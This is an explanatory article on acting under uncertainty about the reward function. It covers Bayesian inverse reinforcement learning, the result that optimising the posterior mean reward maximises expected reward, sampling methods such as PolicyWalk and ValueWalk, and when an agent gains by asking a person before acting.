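# Choosing actions by expected reward when the reward function is uncertain

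## What does it mean to act under uncertainty about the reward function?

A reward function gives a number to each state, action or outcome, where higher means better. In reinforcement learning and much of robot planning, an engineer writes down a reward function, and the agent (a robot or a program) looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Ordinarily the agent treats that one function as correct. An agent that acts under reward uncertainty never observes the true reward function, the one that captures what the person wants. Instead, it holds a probability distribution over several candidate reward functions and updates it on evidence about what people want. It then follows the expected-reward rule, which is to take the action with the highest reward on average across the candidates.

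An early version of the rule comes from medicine. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) worked on advice about prenatal testing, which can detect Down's syndrome but raises the risk of miscarriage. Patients weigh those outcomes very differently, but clinics tended to use a single utility function for everybody (economists say "utility" for roughly what AI researchers call reward), and so recommended testing to all women above 35. A short interview cannot determine a patient's exact utility function, so Chajewska and colleagues treated it as a random variable. They proposed to estimate its distribution from databases of other patients' answers and recommend the strategy with the highest expected utility under that distribution.

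The computer scientist Stuart Russell later turned the idea into a general proposal for AI. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) summarises his 2019 principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

### States, actions and policies

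For a delivery robot on a campus, the state is whatever matters about its present situation: where it is, how much charge it has, and whether it still carries the parcel. An action is something it can do next, such as turning left. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward function $R$. (Usage varies: Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call all five together a Markov decision problem and keep "MDP" for the first four, without the reward function.) The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. ("Markov" means that nothing earlier matters to those probabilities.)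 The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$V^\pi(s_0, R)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots \mid \pi\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the chance events in $T$, such as a wheel slipping or a gate being shut. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

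Given all five ingredients, finding the best policy is a computational problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formalism doesn't specify where $R$ comes from, and calls an MDP without its reward function a world model. An agent under reward uncertainty has the world model and has to work out $R$ from people.

### What people reveal about the reward

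The most studied evidence about a reward function is demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task and the agent tries to infer which reward function would make that behaviour sensible. The answer is almost never unique. Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an expert keeps returning to one state, from which the next step leads at random back to the same state or on to one of two others. The expert may value that state itself, or may value either of the other two and return to the first only to reach it. All three explanations fit the behaviour. More data would not necessarily help, since several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues give this as one reason to infer a distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

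A comparison requires less of the person than a demonstration. The agent shows two trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in two runs), and the person picks the better one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must get past a rug. If both trajectories reach the goal and the person prefers the one that avoids the rug, the answer is evidence against every candidate reward function that favors driving on the rug, but it gives no information about how much the goal matters. A full demonstration gives more information, because the person implicitly preferred that path to every other path they could have shown, including the ones that never reach the goal.

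A reward function that an engineer has written by hand can also serve as evidence about the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the terrain she has in mind, but the robot then encounters lava. Her function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that maximises it literally may drive straight in. The researchers instead treat Alice's function as a proxy reward, a stand-in that provides evidence about the true reward, because they assume engineers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they tested. Where there is no lava, a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to identical behaviour. Alice's choice of proxy therefore gives no evidence about which is correct, and the robot should remain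 unsure whether to avoid lava.

Jeon and colleagues show that all of these kinds of feedback have the same structure. The person chooses from an explicit or implicit set of options, each of which corresponds to some robot behaviour. Even pressing the off switch is such a choice. The person could have done nothing, so pressing it shows that they prefer the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do.

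### Bayes' rule for reward functions

To learn from a choice, the agent needs a human model: an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on the reward function they have in mind. Assuming perfect choices would be fragile, because one slip would rule out the truth for good. The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options exponentially more often. In symbols,

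$$P(c\mid R)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,R(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose and $C$ is the set of all options they could have chosen. The function $\psi$, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, maps an option to the trajectory it stands for. In a comparison, each option is already a trajectory, so $\psi$ leaves it unchanged. For Alice's proxy, $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour the proxy produces in the test environment (strictly, a distribution over trajectories, over which the reward is averaged). $R(\psi(c))$ is the total reward of that trajectory under the candidate $R$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach always picking the best option.

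Bayes' rule then converts this likelihood into a posterior, the updated probability of each candidate:

$$P(R\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'}P(c\mid R')\,P(R')}$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, the probability the agent gave to $R$ before it saw the choice. The denominator adds up the same product over every candidate $R'$, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. If the agent has several pieces of evidence that are independent given the reward function, it multiplies their likelihoods. The evidence can be of different kinds, so a robot can combine demonstrations from training with a press of the off switch. When a demonstration is given as a series of single actions, Ramachandran and Amir put $Q^*(s,a)$ in the exponent in place of the trajectory's reward.

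The exponential form is used partly for convenience. Ramachandran and Amir say that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with. Jeon and colleagues offer a better argument. If the agent knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that fits this knowledge and assumes as little as possible beyond it. This makes it a reasonable default, but doesn't show that people actually choose this way.

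A small calculation shows the machinery at work. The delivery robot has two candidates and starts with even odds between them. Under $R_1$ the person cares about speed. Under $R_2$ they also care a great deal about plants. The robot shows the person two past routes, one that clips a strip of lawn and one that goes round it. $R_1$ scores the lawn route 2.2 points higher than the other, and $R_2$ scores it 2.2 points lower. The person picks the lawn route. With $\beta=1$, the probability of that answer is about 0.9 under $R_1$ and 0.1 under $R_2$, so

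$$P(R_1\mid c)=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}=0.9$$

If the robot had assumed that the person chose less reliably, with $\beta=0.5$, the same answer would have raised its belief only to 0.75. With $\beta=2$, the same answer would have raised it to 0.99.

### The expected-reward rule

Now the robot has to act. Write $D$ for all the evidence so far and $R_i(a)$ for the reward of action $a$ under candidate $i$. The expected-reward rule is

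$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_i P(R_i\mid D)\,R_i(a)$$

where "arg max" means the action that makes the sum largest. When the agent chooses a whole policy, the policy's value $V^\pi(s_0,R_i)$ takes the place of $R_i(a)$.

Suppose a robot that assigns probability 0.9 to $R_1$ and 0.1 to $R_2$ comes to a garden. It can take a shortcut through the flower beds or a detour around them.

| Candidate | Probability | Shortcut | Detour |
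|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ (speed) | 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| $R_2$ (speed and plants) | 0.1 | −50 | 6 |
| Expected reward | | 4 | 6 |

The shortcut's expected reward is $0.9\times 10+0.1\times(-50)=4$. The detour earns 6 either way, so the robot takes the detour. It does this even though it is 90% sure that the shortcut is better. A robot that kept only its most probable candidate would have driven through the flowers, and most large-scale applications of inverse reinforcement learning, according to Bajgar and colleagues, do learn only a single estimate of the reward. (The bottom row is itself a reward function, the mean of the candidates weighted by their probabilities, and the robot behaves just as if someone had handed it that one.)

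The computer scientist Craig Boutilier calls the quantity in the formula "expected expected utility", because it averages once over chance events and again over utility functions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives the same procedure for any unknown quantity, which is to form beliefs about the unknown, average the loss from each action over those beliefs, and choose the action with the lowest average. When the unknown is the reward function and the loss is negative reward, this is the expected-reward rule. The paper also mentions an alternative, minimax, which considers only the worst case. Minimax would also send the robot round the garden, but it would do so even if $R_2$ had a probability of one in a million, whereas the expected-reward rule takes that probability into account.

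Bajgar and colleagues tested how well the rule does when its assumptions hold. They used 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares each, where the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy under the true reward function. The policy with the highest average return under the posterior scored about 75 when a slow, accurate sampling method computed the posterior, and about 71 with their faster approximation. These scores are high for a learner that saw at most 25 actions, but the demonstrator was a simulation that followed the Boltzmann formula, so the learner's human model had the right form from the start.

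### Chance within a problem and doubt about the problem

These averages combine two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, which the MDP's transition function describes. For example, the robot may know that its wheels slip on one wet day in ten. The second is uncertainty about which problem the robot is solving. The robot may not know whether the person cares about flowers, which is a fixed fact and not a matter of chance.

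Economists have argued about this difference for a century. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) traces it to Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, draws the line between physical uncertainty, the randomness inside a given probability model, and model uncertainty, the doubt about which model is correct. He then writes down what expected utility theory does with the pair. For finitely many models $m$ and states $s$, the value of an action is

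$$V(a)=\sum_m \mu(m)\sum_s m(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The inner sum averages the utility $u$ over chance, using the probability $m(s)$ that a model assigns to each state. The outer sum averages over doubt about which model is right, using the decision maker's probability $\mu(m)$ for each model. Both are weighted averages, so they combine into a single average in which each state has overall probability $\bar\mu(s)=\sum_m\mu(m)\,m(s)$. The combined formula no longer distinguishes chance from doubt.

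Marinacci illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or green in an unknown mix. Someone who thinks every mix equally likely values a one-euro bet on any colour at a third of a euro. If they are then told that there are exactly 30 balls of each colour, they still value every bet at a third of a euro, even though they have learned the exact mix. Marinacci doubts that this is plausible, and people's choices often do depend on whether the odds are known. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes a subject who bought more of an asset that paid off in the state with known odds than of a cheaper asset whose odds were unknown. No single assignment of probabilities can explain this pattern if the subject also prefers better odds of more money. This is evidence about how people behave, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should do the same. According to the Stanford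 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though risk aversion and imprecise probabilities are among the main challenges to it.

In Marinacci's formula, the probabilities are uncertain and the utility function is fixed, but in the delivery robot example the utility function itself is uncertain. To fit this case into the same scheme, we can treat which reward function is correct as another unknown fact about the world, alongside the weather, and average over it too.

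Suppose a second robot knows that $R_2$ is correct and can drive between the flower beds. On average, nine in ten of its crossings succeed and earn 10, while in the tenth its wheels slip and the total is −50. Its shortcut therefore also has an expected reward of 4, and it takes the detour, as the delivery robot does. Over a hundred crossings, the second robot would wreck about ten flower beds. The delivery robot would wreck a hundred, and either all of them would matter to someone or none would. Asking the owner would resolve the delivery robot's uncertainty, but it wouldn't stop the second robot's wheels from slipping. For a single trip with nobody around to ask, the expected-reward rule treats the two robots identically.

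### What the rule takes for granted

The agent needs a list of candidate reward functions, and the formulas work as intended only if the list includes the true one or something close to it. Marinacci makes the corresponding assumption for probability models and says that it is unverifiable in general. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, say that the assumption is often questionable because models are by nature simplifications.

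It also needs probabilities for the candidates. Before any evidence arrives, these come from a prior that somebody has to choose. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an agent that knows nothing about the rewards, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior centred on zero where most states probably matter little, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few valuable goals. Computing the posterior after evidence arrives has held the field back, because the obvious method solves a new planning problem for every candidate it considers, so earlier Bayesian methods were mostly limited to small problems. The method of Bajgar and colleagues, from August 2026, is the first of its kind to train from raw pixels. On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, it scored 19.7 and 701, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong imitation method that keeps no posterior over rewards.

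Finally, the candidate reward functions must share a common scale. Otherwise, adding $R_1$'s 10 to $R_2$'s −50 is like adding metres to miles. Chajewska and colleagues set a common scale by assigning 1 to each patient's best outcome and 0 to the worst.

The arithmetic in the table is simple, and any errors arise before it: the posterior can be more concentrated than the evidence warrants, the true reward function can be missing from the list, or the model of human behavior can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the last error with a robot that watches a shopper buy the only packet of peanuts they noticed and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

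## Why is maximising expected reward the same as optimising one average reward function?

At the garden, the delivery robot made the same choice as an ordinary planner given the mean of its two candidate reward functions. For a single choice, this follows from simple arithmetic. It is less obvious when the agent has to choose a whole policy, since each candidate has its own best policy and there is no sensible way to average policies. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward function also maximises expected reward.

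### The theorem and its proof

They begin with a loss function. If the true reward function is $R$ and the agent follows policy $\pi$, then from each state it loses the gap between the best achievable value and the value it gets. Put these gaps in a vector with one entry per state, and measure the vector's size with a norm:

$$L^p(R,\pi)=\lVert V^*(R)-V^\pi(R)\rVert_p$$

With $p=1$ the norm adds up the gaps, and with $p=2$ it is ordinary Euclidean length. The agent doesn't know $R$, so it looks for the policy with the lowest expected loss under its posterior. By Theorem 3 of the paper, it can find this policy by solving the MDP with the mean reward function $\bar R=\mathbb{E}[R]$ in place of the true one.

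To prove it, fix a policy $\pi$. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next (this is the Bellman equation):

$$V^\pi(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s')$$

There is one such equation per state. Stack them into vectors, write $T^\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and solve for the values:

$$V^\pi=R+\gamma T^\pi V^\pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$$

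The inverse exists because $\gamma<1$, and it equals the sum $I+\gamma T^\pi+\gamma^2(T^\pi)^2+\dots$ Its row for state $s$, written $w(s,\pi)$, therefore lists how often the agent expects to visit each state after starting from $s$, with later visits discounted. So

$$V^\pi(s,R)=w(s,\pi)\cdot R$$

$R$ does not appear inside $w$. Where a fixed policy takes the agent depends on the policy and the dynamics, and has nothing to do with what the places are worth. Value is therefore linear in the reward function, and the expectation passes through:

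$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s,R)\big]=w(s,\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}[R]=V^\pi(s,\bar R)$$

Every policy's expected value equals its value under $\bar R$, so the same policy maximises both. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state, so one policy maximises expected value whatever the starting state. That policy also minimises the expected gap between $V^*(s,R)$ and the value the agent achieves, because $V^*(s,R)$ doesn't depend on what the agent does.

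Ramachandran and Amir claim the result for every $p$, but it fails for $p=2$. The argument works state by state, and adding up the states proves the result only for $p=1$. Suppose there are two starting states that cannot reach each other, and two equally likely reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward function loses 0 in the first state and 10 in the second if $R_1$ is true, and the reverse if $R_2$ is true. Its average loss is 10, whether we add the losses across states or take the Euclidean length of the loss vector. Another policy loses nothing in either state under $R_1$, but 10 and 10.2 under $R_2$. Its average loss is 10.1 by addition, which is slightly worse, but only 7.1 by Euclidean length, because the length of a vector with two nonzero losses is less than their sum. This matters little in practice, because an agent starts in some state,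 and the state-by-state argument covers the expected value from there.

The result also holds when rewards depend on the action and when policies act at random. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, cover both cases by writing the return of a policy as $u_\pi\cdot r$, where $u_\pi$ counts discounted visits to each state-action pair. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity in $r$ to show that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward function minimises Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the posterior.

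### Same mean, same behaviour

Suppose a robot thinks driving over a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, so its expected reward is 0. Another robot is certain that lava is worth exactly 0. If each square of grass is worth −1, both robots will leave the grass and drive over the lava, and an observer couldn't tell from their behaviour which one was uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in the appendix to their paper on proxy rewards. They built a method for getting the right uncertainty about lava, but note that maximising expected reward "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". In their experiments, they instead planned for the worst of a sample of reward functions.

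Lopsided stakes still change the agent's behaviour, because they move the mean. If the bad candidate puts lava at −50 instead of −10, the mean falls to −20 and the robot stays off the lava, even though the good candidate is just as likely as before. A robot that picked one candidate by tossing a coin would drive into the lava half the time. The spread around the mean makes no difference, so a very uncertain agent can act as decisively as a certain one.

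### A winner that is best under no candidate

A robot is fetching lunch for someone who either loves curry and can't stand sushi, or the other way round. The two candidate reward functions are equally likely, and both give a sandwich a reward of 6.

| | Curry | Sushi | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| $R_2$ | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The robot buys the sandwich, even though it is not the person's favourite under either candidate reward function. The sandwich falls 4 short of the best option under both candidates, while curry falls short by 0 under one and 10 under the other, an average of 5.

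If $R_1$ has probability $q$, curry has expected reward $10q$ and sushi $10(1-q)$, so the sandwich has the highest expected reward when $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot buys sushi below that range and curry above it. A robot that acted on its most probable candidate reward function would never buy the sandwich. Neither would one that chose the action most likely to be optimal, because the sandwich is not optimal under either candidate. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould et al., 2025) uses this last rule, but only as an interim policy while the learner is still collecting demonstrations.

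The same pattern appears at larger scale in the gridworlds of Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 paper. The policy that is optimal under the true reward scores 100 on that reward but averaged only 64 across the posterior, while the policy optimised for the mean reward function averaged 112. Scores can exceed 100 because other candidate reward functions contain larger rewards than the true one. The truly optimal policy crosses squares that the demonstrations gave no information about, which was a poor bet on the available evidence even though it turned out to be right.

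The mean reward function doesn't necessarily describe anyone's taste. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, warn that one reward function fitted to demonstrations from several people is an average that "represents nobody". They pooled 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts with different tastes, and their method, which lets the number of reward functions grow with the data, assigned every demonstration to the correct expert. Their problem differs from the lunch example because averaging the rewards of several people decides how much each person's wishes count. At lunch there is only one person and one candidate reward function is correct, so choosing the sandwich is a hedge against not knowing which one.

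### When the equivalence breaks

The proof takes $w$ out of the expectation, which is valid only if $w$ is the same under every candidate. It also assumes that the agent maximises the plain expectation. These requirements give three conditions.

The equivalence assumes that the agent knows the dynamics, because value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. For example, suppose a machine gives 1 point per step for as long as it runs, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The machine either never breaks or breaks after one step, with equal probability. Staying at the machine is worth 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, so 5.5 on average. Averaging the dynamics first gives a machine with an even chance of breaking at every step, where staying is worth only $1/(1-0.45)\approx1.8$. An agent that planned with the averaged machine would leave for a sure 4 points,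 even though staying is worth 5.5 on average.

If the doubts about dynamics and reward are independent, the agent can still replace the rewards by their mean. It just can't do the same with the dynamics. As *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out, a state no longer has a single value when the model is unknown, so ordinary planning methods, which rely on such values, don't carry over directly. Policies that remember the past can in principle do better, since past transitions are evidence about which model is right. (In that paper's experiments, existing algorithms for finding such policies still did worse than its own memoryless ones.)

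**The equivalence assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward.** If the lunch robot can phone first, it will go to the curry house under $R_1$ and the sushi bar under $R_2$. Its destination then depends on which candidate is true, so $w$ can't be taken outside the expectation. The robot earns 10 either way, compared with 6 for the best plan that ignores the answer. The mean reward function doesn't capture those extra 4 points, and whether they justify asking is a value-of-information question.

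**The objective is linear in the reward.** Brown and colleagues work with conditional value at risk, which is the average return over some worst fraction of cases. Over the worst half of the posterior, curry is worth 0 to the undecided robot but 5 to a robot that is certain of that value. Curry has the same mean value for both robots but a different conditional value at risk, so a planner that uses this measure needs the whole posterior. A planner also needs it for the reliability standard that Bajgar and colleagues set in their 2025 paper, a high probability of coming within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best possible return. The sandwich always comes within the margin when $\epsilon=4$, but when $\epsilon=3$ it never does, and curry does half the time.

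### Estimating the mean with PolicyWalk

The theorem replaces a nasty optimisation over policies with one ordinary planning problem, but somebody still has to find $\bar R$. The posterior has no convenient formula for its mean, even with a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward functions:

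1. Pick a random reward function $R$ and compute its optimal policy $\pi$.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function $\tilde R$, which differs by one small step on the grid.
3. Check whether $\pi$ is still optimal for $\tilde R$. If some action now beats the one $\pi$ takes, repair the policy, starting from $\pi$.
4. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,P(\tilde R\mid D)/P(R\mid D)\}$, and otherwise stay put. Return to step 2.

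The walk always accepts a more probable neighbour and sometimes accepts a less probable one. Acceptance depends only on the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, so the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels and need not be computed. In step 3, a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy almost unchanged, so a few improvement steps are enough where a naive sampler would plan from scratch. The average of the visited reward functions estimates $\bar R$.

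The paper also proves that the walk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states $N$, provided that the prior is uniform and rewards are no larger than about $1/N$. The size limit matters because the Boltzmann formula is sensitive to scale. With 1,000 states, rewards of at most 1/1000, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, one observed action can shift the odds between two candidates by at most about 4%. The paper calls the limit harmless because one can multiply the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but doing so doesn't increase the evidence's effect on the posterior. Raising the rationality parameter would, but the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially in that parameter. The proof of fast convergence therefore mostly covers posteriors that the evidence has hardly changed.

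The experiments used random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated imperfect experts. One was a reinforcement learner stopped just before it converged, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was substantially closer to the true rewards than the single reward function returned by an earlier algorithm of Ng and Russell. It also lost less value, measured with the $p=1$ norm, for which the theorem does hold. In a further test on simulated adventure games, a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards did better than priors without that assumption.

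These results favour the Bayesian method as a whole, but they are weaker evidence for using the mean in particular, because the rival algorithm differed in several ways at once. Ramachandran and Amir do connect the two methods, by showing that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular sharply peaked prior.

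### The mean or the most probable reward function?

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argued that the most probable reward function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is a better choice than the mean. They objected that the mean averages over the whole space of reward functions, including infinitely many that don't fit the expert's behaviour, and that optimising it can lead to actions the expert would never take.

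One example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so moving right is always best. The learner sees the correct action in all five states and has to infer the two end rewards, each between 0 and 1. Optimising the mean reward function makes it jump back at the left end. With a uniform prior, it also jumps back from the next state. The most probable reward function gives the correct policy in both cases.

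The prior explains much of the mean's poor result. Choi and Kim say that they centred the prior on the true rewards, using bell curves centred on 0.1 and 1, but cutting the curves off at 0 and 1 moved their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. If a blocked move at either end leaves the agent where it is, moving right from the left end is best only when the reward at the right end is at least 3.9 times the reward at the left. The prior means fall far short of that ratio, and only about 13% of the uniform prior meets the condition. The peak of the bell-curve prior was still exactly at the true rewards, so the most probable reward function was correct before any data were observed.

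The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a convex region, because linear inequalities define it, so the average of reward functions in the region is also in it. The expert's policy can therefore be suboptimal for the mean reward function only if the posterior gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert acted suboptimally. If that doubt is warranted, departing from the expert's policy is a reasonable bet; otherwise, the posterior is wrong.

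Choi and Kim's larger tests are more of a challenge. In gridworlds, they compared the two estimates using the same prior and human model, and averaged the results over ten sets of demonstrations. Lower values are better in all the results.

| Prior | Grid and number of weights | Value lost: mean | Value lost: most probable | Weight error: mean | Weight error: most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
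| Uniform | 24×24, 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
| Uniform | 24×24, 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 8.46 |
| Uniform | 32×32, 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 3.78 | 5.68 |
| Uniform | 32×32, 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.50 |
| Gaussian | 24×24, 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian | 24×24, 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Gaussian | 32×32, 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian | 32×32, 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |

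The most probable reward function did better on lost value in seven of eight comparisons, but with the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four comparisons. Their report that the most probable reward function was consistently better on both measures is therefore not quite accurate.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares policies on average over the posterior and assumes that the posterior is right and the mean is exact. The uniform prior was wrong, since Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a Gaussian. In the Gaussian rows the prior was right, so the mean's losses there must have another cause. One possibility is that the human model allowed for Boltzmann mistakes, while the demonstrator followed an optimal policy. The sampler was also slow to converge, and it produced no result for the largest problems. With only ten sets of demonstrations, the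 losses could also be due to chance. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

A simulated car race gave a similar result. The expert's reward function gave high speed a weight of 0.1, against 1 for reaching the goal. The mean reward function put the weight on speed at 0.32 and the most probable one put it at 0.29, both about three times too high. Because of the mean's slightly larger error, the car optimising it kept driving to collect the reward for speed and took 33 steps to finish, compared with 25 for the most probable reward function and 20 for the expert.

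Ramachandran and Amir argue against using only the most probable candidate because posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, and the highest one may represent the rest of the distribution poorly. In the garden example, the robot drives through the flowers if it keeps only the candidate it considers 90% likely. Choi and Kim's method, which looks for the highest peak by following the gradient uphill, may also stop at a lower one.

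The better argument for the mean is the theorem that, for an agent that must act once and trusts its posterior, no other estimate does better on average. Calling the mean "representative" is less accurate, since the sandwich represents neither candidate. The most probable reward function takes less computation to find, and Choi and Kim's results suggest that it can perform better when the posterior is off. Much of the field uses it in effect, since they show that several standard algorithms amount to finding a posterior peak under some choice of prior and likelihood.

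### How researchers compute the posterior now

PolicyWalk's weak point is planning. Even with its repairs, it has to keep track of the optimal policy for every reward function it visits. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), turned the calculation round. Getting from rewards to optimal Q-values requires solving a planning problem, but getting from Q-values to rewards takes one line:

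$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

The ValueWalk sampler therefore samples Q-values and computes the reward function from them at each step. It uses the reward to evaluate the prior and the Q-values to evaluate the likelihood. The calculation is also smooth enough to have a usable gradient, so the sampler can propose distant but plausible moves instead of small random ones.

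On a gridworld with 9 states, PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds per effectively independent sample and ValueWalk needed 0.20. With 144 states, they needed 246 and 0.77 seconds. PolicyWalk with the gradient-based moves took 18 seconds, so the better moves made sampling about 13 times faster and the switch to Q-values made it a further 24 times faster. The samplers produced matching posteriors. On harder control tasks, ValueWalk still took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took a few minutes. AVRIL is an older method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. It is faster partly because it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes its posterior over rewards too narrow.

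QVIRL, a 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues, combines the two ideas. It trains a neural network to output a bell-shaped distribution over Q-values, including how they vary together, and derives the distribution over rewards from that. In the 100 test gridworlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk's and 52% for AVRIL's.

Choosing the action with the highest average optimal Q-value is a different rule from optimising the mean reward function. Suppose the lunch robot can buy the sandwich here or walk to a street that has both a curry house and a sushi bar. Under either candidate reward function, the best plan from that street earns 10, so the street's average optimal Q-value is 10 and the robot sets off. But when it arrives, it still doesn't know which restaurant to choose, and it can expect only 5. Each candidate's optimal Q-value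 assumes that the agent will go on to follow that candidate's best policy, which an agent that learns nothing on the way cannot do. Under the mean reward function, the street has its correct value of 5, so the robot buys the sandwich.

In their control experiments, Bajgar and colleagues used a similar shortcut, picking the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples. It did no visible harm there, since with 15 demonstrations the agent performed close to the expert's level on all three tasks.

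## When does uncertainty about the reward make an agent ask or defer?

Phoning first was worth 4 points to the lunch robot, but the mean reward function cannot represent this gain. When an agent can still learn about the reward, it has to plan for what it might find out, so the uncertainty itself affects its behaviour.

### Planning over beliefs

We can treat the true reward function as a hidden part of the state that never changes but affects some of the agent's observations. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent chooses its actions based on the visible state $s$ and its current posterior $b$, where $b_i$ is the probability of candidate $R_i$.

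An action can now do two things. It can move the robot to a new state $s'$, and it can produce an observation $o$, such as an answer to a question, which turns $b$ into an updated posterior $b^o$. The value of the best plan is

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_i b_i R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o}P(s',o\mid s,a,b)\,V(s',b^o)\Big]$$

The first sum is the expected reward of the next action. The second covers everything afterwards, including the better choices the agent can make with a better posterior. If no action ever produces informative observations, $b$ stays the same and the equation reduces to ordinary planning with the mean reward function, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game*.

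Take the delivery robot at the garden again, which gives probability 0.9 to $R_1$ (shortcut worth 10) and 0.1 to $R_2$ (shortcut worth −50). Without asking, it takes the detour and gets 6. Now suppose the owner is on the phone and will say truthfully whether the flowers matter. Under $R_1$ the robot will take the shortcut and under $R_2$ the detour, so before it hears the answer it expects

$$0.9\times 10+0.1\times 6=9.6$$

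The answer is worth 3.6 points. If the delay and the bother to the owner would take away fewer points than that, the robot should ask. Otherwise, it should take the detour.

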